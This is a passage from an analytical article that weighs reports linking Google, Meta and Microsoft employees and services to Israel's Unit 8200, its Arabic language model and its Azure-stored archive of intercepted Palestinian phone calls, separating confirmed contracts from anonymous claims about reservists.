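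Google didn't mention Israel, Unit 8200 or AI in its answer, and it neither confirmed nor disputed that its employees worked on these tools. Meta's and Microsoft's silence is no more informative, since large companies seldom discuss their employees' military service with reporters.

### Three claims that retellings merge

Reports that employees of the three companies did reserve duty in Unit 8200 do not establish that skills they learned at work improved the unit's AI, and neither claim means that Google, Meta or Microsoft supplied anything or took part. Summaries tend to conflate these claims. For example, an overview by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre mentions Google Cloud employees who worked directly with the IDF to deliver AI tools, and in the next sentence mentions tech employees on reserve duty who helped to build the Arabic model. A reader could easily take them for the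 same people, although the Google Cloud staff were doing their jobs and the reservists were serving in the army.

The evidence that employees served comes mostly from anonymous sources. The Jerusalem Post attributes the New York Times's version to three people, while Erekat attributes it to two. The one named source, Avi Hasson, runs Startup Nation Central, an Israeli nonprofit that connects investors with companies. He told the Times that reservists from Meta, Google and Microsoft had become central to innovation in drones and data fusion (combining information from different sources). Hasson's organisation promotes Israeli technology, and Erekat doesn't explain how he knew about the reservists' work.

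In August 2025 the Guardian used leaked Microsoft documents to identify several of the company's Israel-based employees who helped manage its projects with Unit 8200. All of them had posted online that they were veterans of the unit or reservists in it, Arab News reports. This doesn't show that any of them built AI tools while on reserve duty. No comparable evidence about Google or Meta seems to be public.

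The reservists very likely brought their professional skills to the unit, because engineers who train language models for a living still know how to do it when they are called up. Erekat also describes the Studio as a place that matched experts with AI projects, which suggests that the unit wanted reservists for their expertise. But nobody has identified a particular method that came from Google, Meta or Microsoft, and AI21 Labs is the only employer to confirm that its employees took part in the Arabic model.

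### How far Google's argument goes

Google is right that an employer doesn't direct reserve duty. The state decides who serves and what they do, and the employer has to give them leave. A hospital doesn't join a war when the army calls up one of its surgeons, even one who learned to operate there.

Still, "not connected" is a stronger claim than "not directed". The security source who spoke to +972 Magazine said that the reservists brought knowledge that very few companies had. People get such knowledge by working at those companies. Some of it is general skill that an engineer can take to any job, but some may be confidential, such as how a company trains its models, and employees normally promise not to share that. The source didn't say which kind the reservists brought. If it was confidential, the companies may have been the victims of a leak rather than participants in the work.

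According to Erekat, Hasson said that the reservists brought know-how and also access to key technologies that the military did not have. That could mean that they knew how to use commercial tools, or that they could get hold of their employers' technology. Erekat's English reads like a translation back from Arabic, so we can't tell from the word "access" which was meant.

Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist who studies the Israeli military's use of technology, has gone further, saying that mobilised employees asked their companies for help. If true, this would seriously weaken Google's argument, because a company that agrees to such a request has made its own decision. But no such request to any of the three companies appears to be public, and her statement is hard to rely on without a document or a first-hand witness.

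Microsoft (2025) disclosed that it gave the Israeli government limited emergency support in the weeks after 7 October to help rescue hostages. It said it approved some requests and refused others, but didn't say who made them. A Washington Post investigation, as summarised by the progressive American news site Common Dreams, reported that in November 2024 an employee asked for access to Google's Gemini model on behalf of the IDF. Neither account describes the people who made the requests as reservists.

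### Microsoft's contracts with the military

The evidence that companies supplied the military is independent of the reservists and is strongest for Microsoft. According to Fortune's version of a February 2025 Associated Press investigation based on internal company information, the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI peaked in March 2024 at nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack (Fortune, 2025). The military was also storing more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers.

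The figure of 200 compares a wartime peak with a single week of peace, so it may partly reflect how little the military used these services before. It also covers the whole military. The Week reported it as a 200-fold rise in activity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, but the Associated Press was measuring the use of AI, which is only one of the services sold there.

The internal data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, Value the Markets' copy of a later Associated Press story. The agency reported in Fortune in May 2025 that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and could then compare the results with its own targeting systems.

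Microsoft responded that month, saying that an internal review and an outside one had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It confirmed that it sold the defence ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. But it also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. The reviews therefore didn't cover much of what critics were asking about.

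### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a huge archive of Palestinians' recorded phone calls. The unit had a separate area within the cloud. Calcalist, an Israeli business daily, puts the archive at about 8,000 terabytes and repeats the unit's unofficial slogan, "a million calls an hour". The Decoder reports 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, but says it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

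These figures make it more plausible that most of the Arabic model's 100 billion words could have come from phone calls. At a million calls an hour, the unit would collect the 200 million or more it needed in about nine days. That rate comes from a slogan, not a measurement, and the unit would still have had to transcribe the calls, but the size of the archive no longer looks like an obstacle. No source says that the unit trained the model on calls stored with Microsoft.

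The unit wanted a language model on its own offline system, yet it kept intercepted calls on a foreign company's servers. Perhaps it thought the recordings were less sensitive than its analysts' questions, which reveal whom it is looking for. The Associated Press reported that the war had strained the military's own servers, so the unit may also have run out of space.

After the story appeared, the IDF denied it, saying that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. The statement was quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet that rejected the denial. It is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's list of services from May, which included cloud services for the defence ministry. Seven weeks later, Microsoft contradicted the denial more directly.

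### What Microsoft cut off, and what it kept

On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some services to "a unit within the Israel Ministry of Defense". A second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith doesn't name Unit 8200 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, but the Guardian's allegations were about that unit, and Israeli and international media treated it as the one affected.

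The investigators looked at Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages. They never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft's policy is not to read customers' content in this kind of investigation. So Microsoft could confirm that the ministry was using storage and AI, but not what was in the recordings. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not get.

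The cut-off applied to particular subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It did not end Microsoft's business with the ministry, and Smith said cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. Smith's message didn't mention reservists, and disabling a subscription could not affect what an engineer does on reserve duty. The cut-off also may not have protected the people whose calls the unit had recorded, since the ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

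Even so, the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says this was perhaps the first time since the war began that a major American technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army.

In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after the parent company investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. Microsoft put Microsoft France in charge of the Israeli office. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the first review had cleared the company partly because the best-informed people had said the least. The Guardian had reported in 2025 that executives in the United States were asking whether Israeli staff had felt more loyal to their country than to Microsoft and had concealed information.

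If the people who manage a military contract also belong to the unit that is the customer, the company may not learn what the customer is doing. This is a better reason to care about employees' ties to Unit 8200 than the idea that Microsoft sent them there. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promised, among other changes, to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. Foreign governments issue these clearances, according to the Guardian's report on the inquiry, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such a clearance can bar an employee from telling a manager in Seattle about secret work. The summary does not mention reserve duty.

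It does confirm that the factual findings of September 2025 stand and that Microsoft still sells the ministry the kinds of services it listed in May 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported in May that the ministry's Office and Windows licences had also remained in place, despite pressure from finance officials to switch to Google's office software. The news agency JNS expected the ministry to seek to renew its main Microsoft contracts later in the year, probably on a smaller scale.

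In a newer dispute over a different system, two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority on 7 December 2026 to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports that the groups relied on internal Microsoft records from whistleblowers. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer any questions from regulators. The cut-off did not settle the argument over Israeli data on Dutch servers, but nothing in the complaint links the app to the Studio.

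### Google and Project Nimbus

Google's main contract with Israel is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the government and the military. Employees have protested it for years, and in April 2024 Google fired 28 of them over a sit-in, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft is not part of Nimbus.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says Google has publicly claimed to work only with civilian agencies in Israel, but other reporting contradicts this. Context's *One Year of War in Gaza* recounts that Time magazine saw a company document in 2024 showing that Google provided cloud services to the defence ministry and had negotiated a closer partnership during the war. The Washington Post later found that Google Cloud staff had worked directly with the IDF.

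The International Business Times UK quotes a narrower statement, that the contracts avoid "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The same documents don't disprove it, because a defence ministry can buy computing unrelated to either. The Gemini request of November 2024 comes closer to disproving it, since the IDF wanted to build its own AI assistant to process documents and audio, which sounds much like intelligence work and somewhat like Unit 8200's chatbot. But Common Dreams doesn't connect the request to Unit 8200 or report whether Google granted it, and the unit's own Arabic model was already well advanced by then.

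Who Profits, a research centre that campaigns against companies involved in the occupation, says Google once provided the defence ministry's research directorate with development services for large language models adapted to Hebrew and Arabic. If that work contributed to Unit 8200's model, it would directly link Google to the Studio's best-documented tool. But Who Profits doesn't mention Unit 8200 in connection with these services, and the directorate also supports openly published language technology for both languages, so the services may have been for that.

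One further allegation came in February 2026, when a former employee told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Google had broken its own AI policies by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage. Google denied violating its policies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The complaint concerned a customer's use of Gemini, not a reservist's. It linked the work to operations in Gaza but offered no concrete evidence, the International Business Times UK reports.

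### Meta

No source appears to report that Meta had a contract for any of this work or supplied a product for it. The only evidence of Meta's involvement is the reports that some of its employees served.

Meta's software appears in accounts of the Israeli military. Jack Poulson, a researcher who writes about technology companies' military ties, describes an army developers' conference at a Microsoft campus in Israel where the lectures covered React, tools for building web pages. Meta created React, but anyone can download it free, so a lecture about it isn't evidence that Meta has a relationship with the army. Meta also owns WhatsApp, and membership in WhatsApp groups reportedly counted towards Lavender scores. But an army can learn who is in a group without Meta's help, from a captured phone or an informer.

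Unit 8200 may have built its Arabic model on Meta's Llama, though no one has reported that it did. The unit probably started from an existing open model, and Llama was among the best known when the work began. Llama's terms prohibited military use at the time, but the unit could have downloaded the model to an offline system and ignored the terms without Meta finding out.
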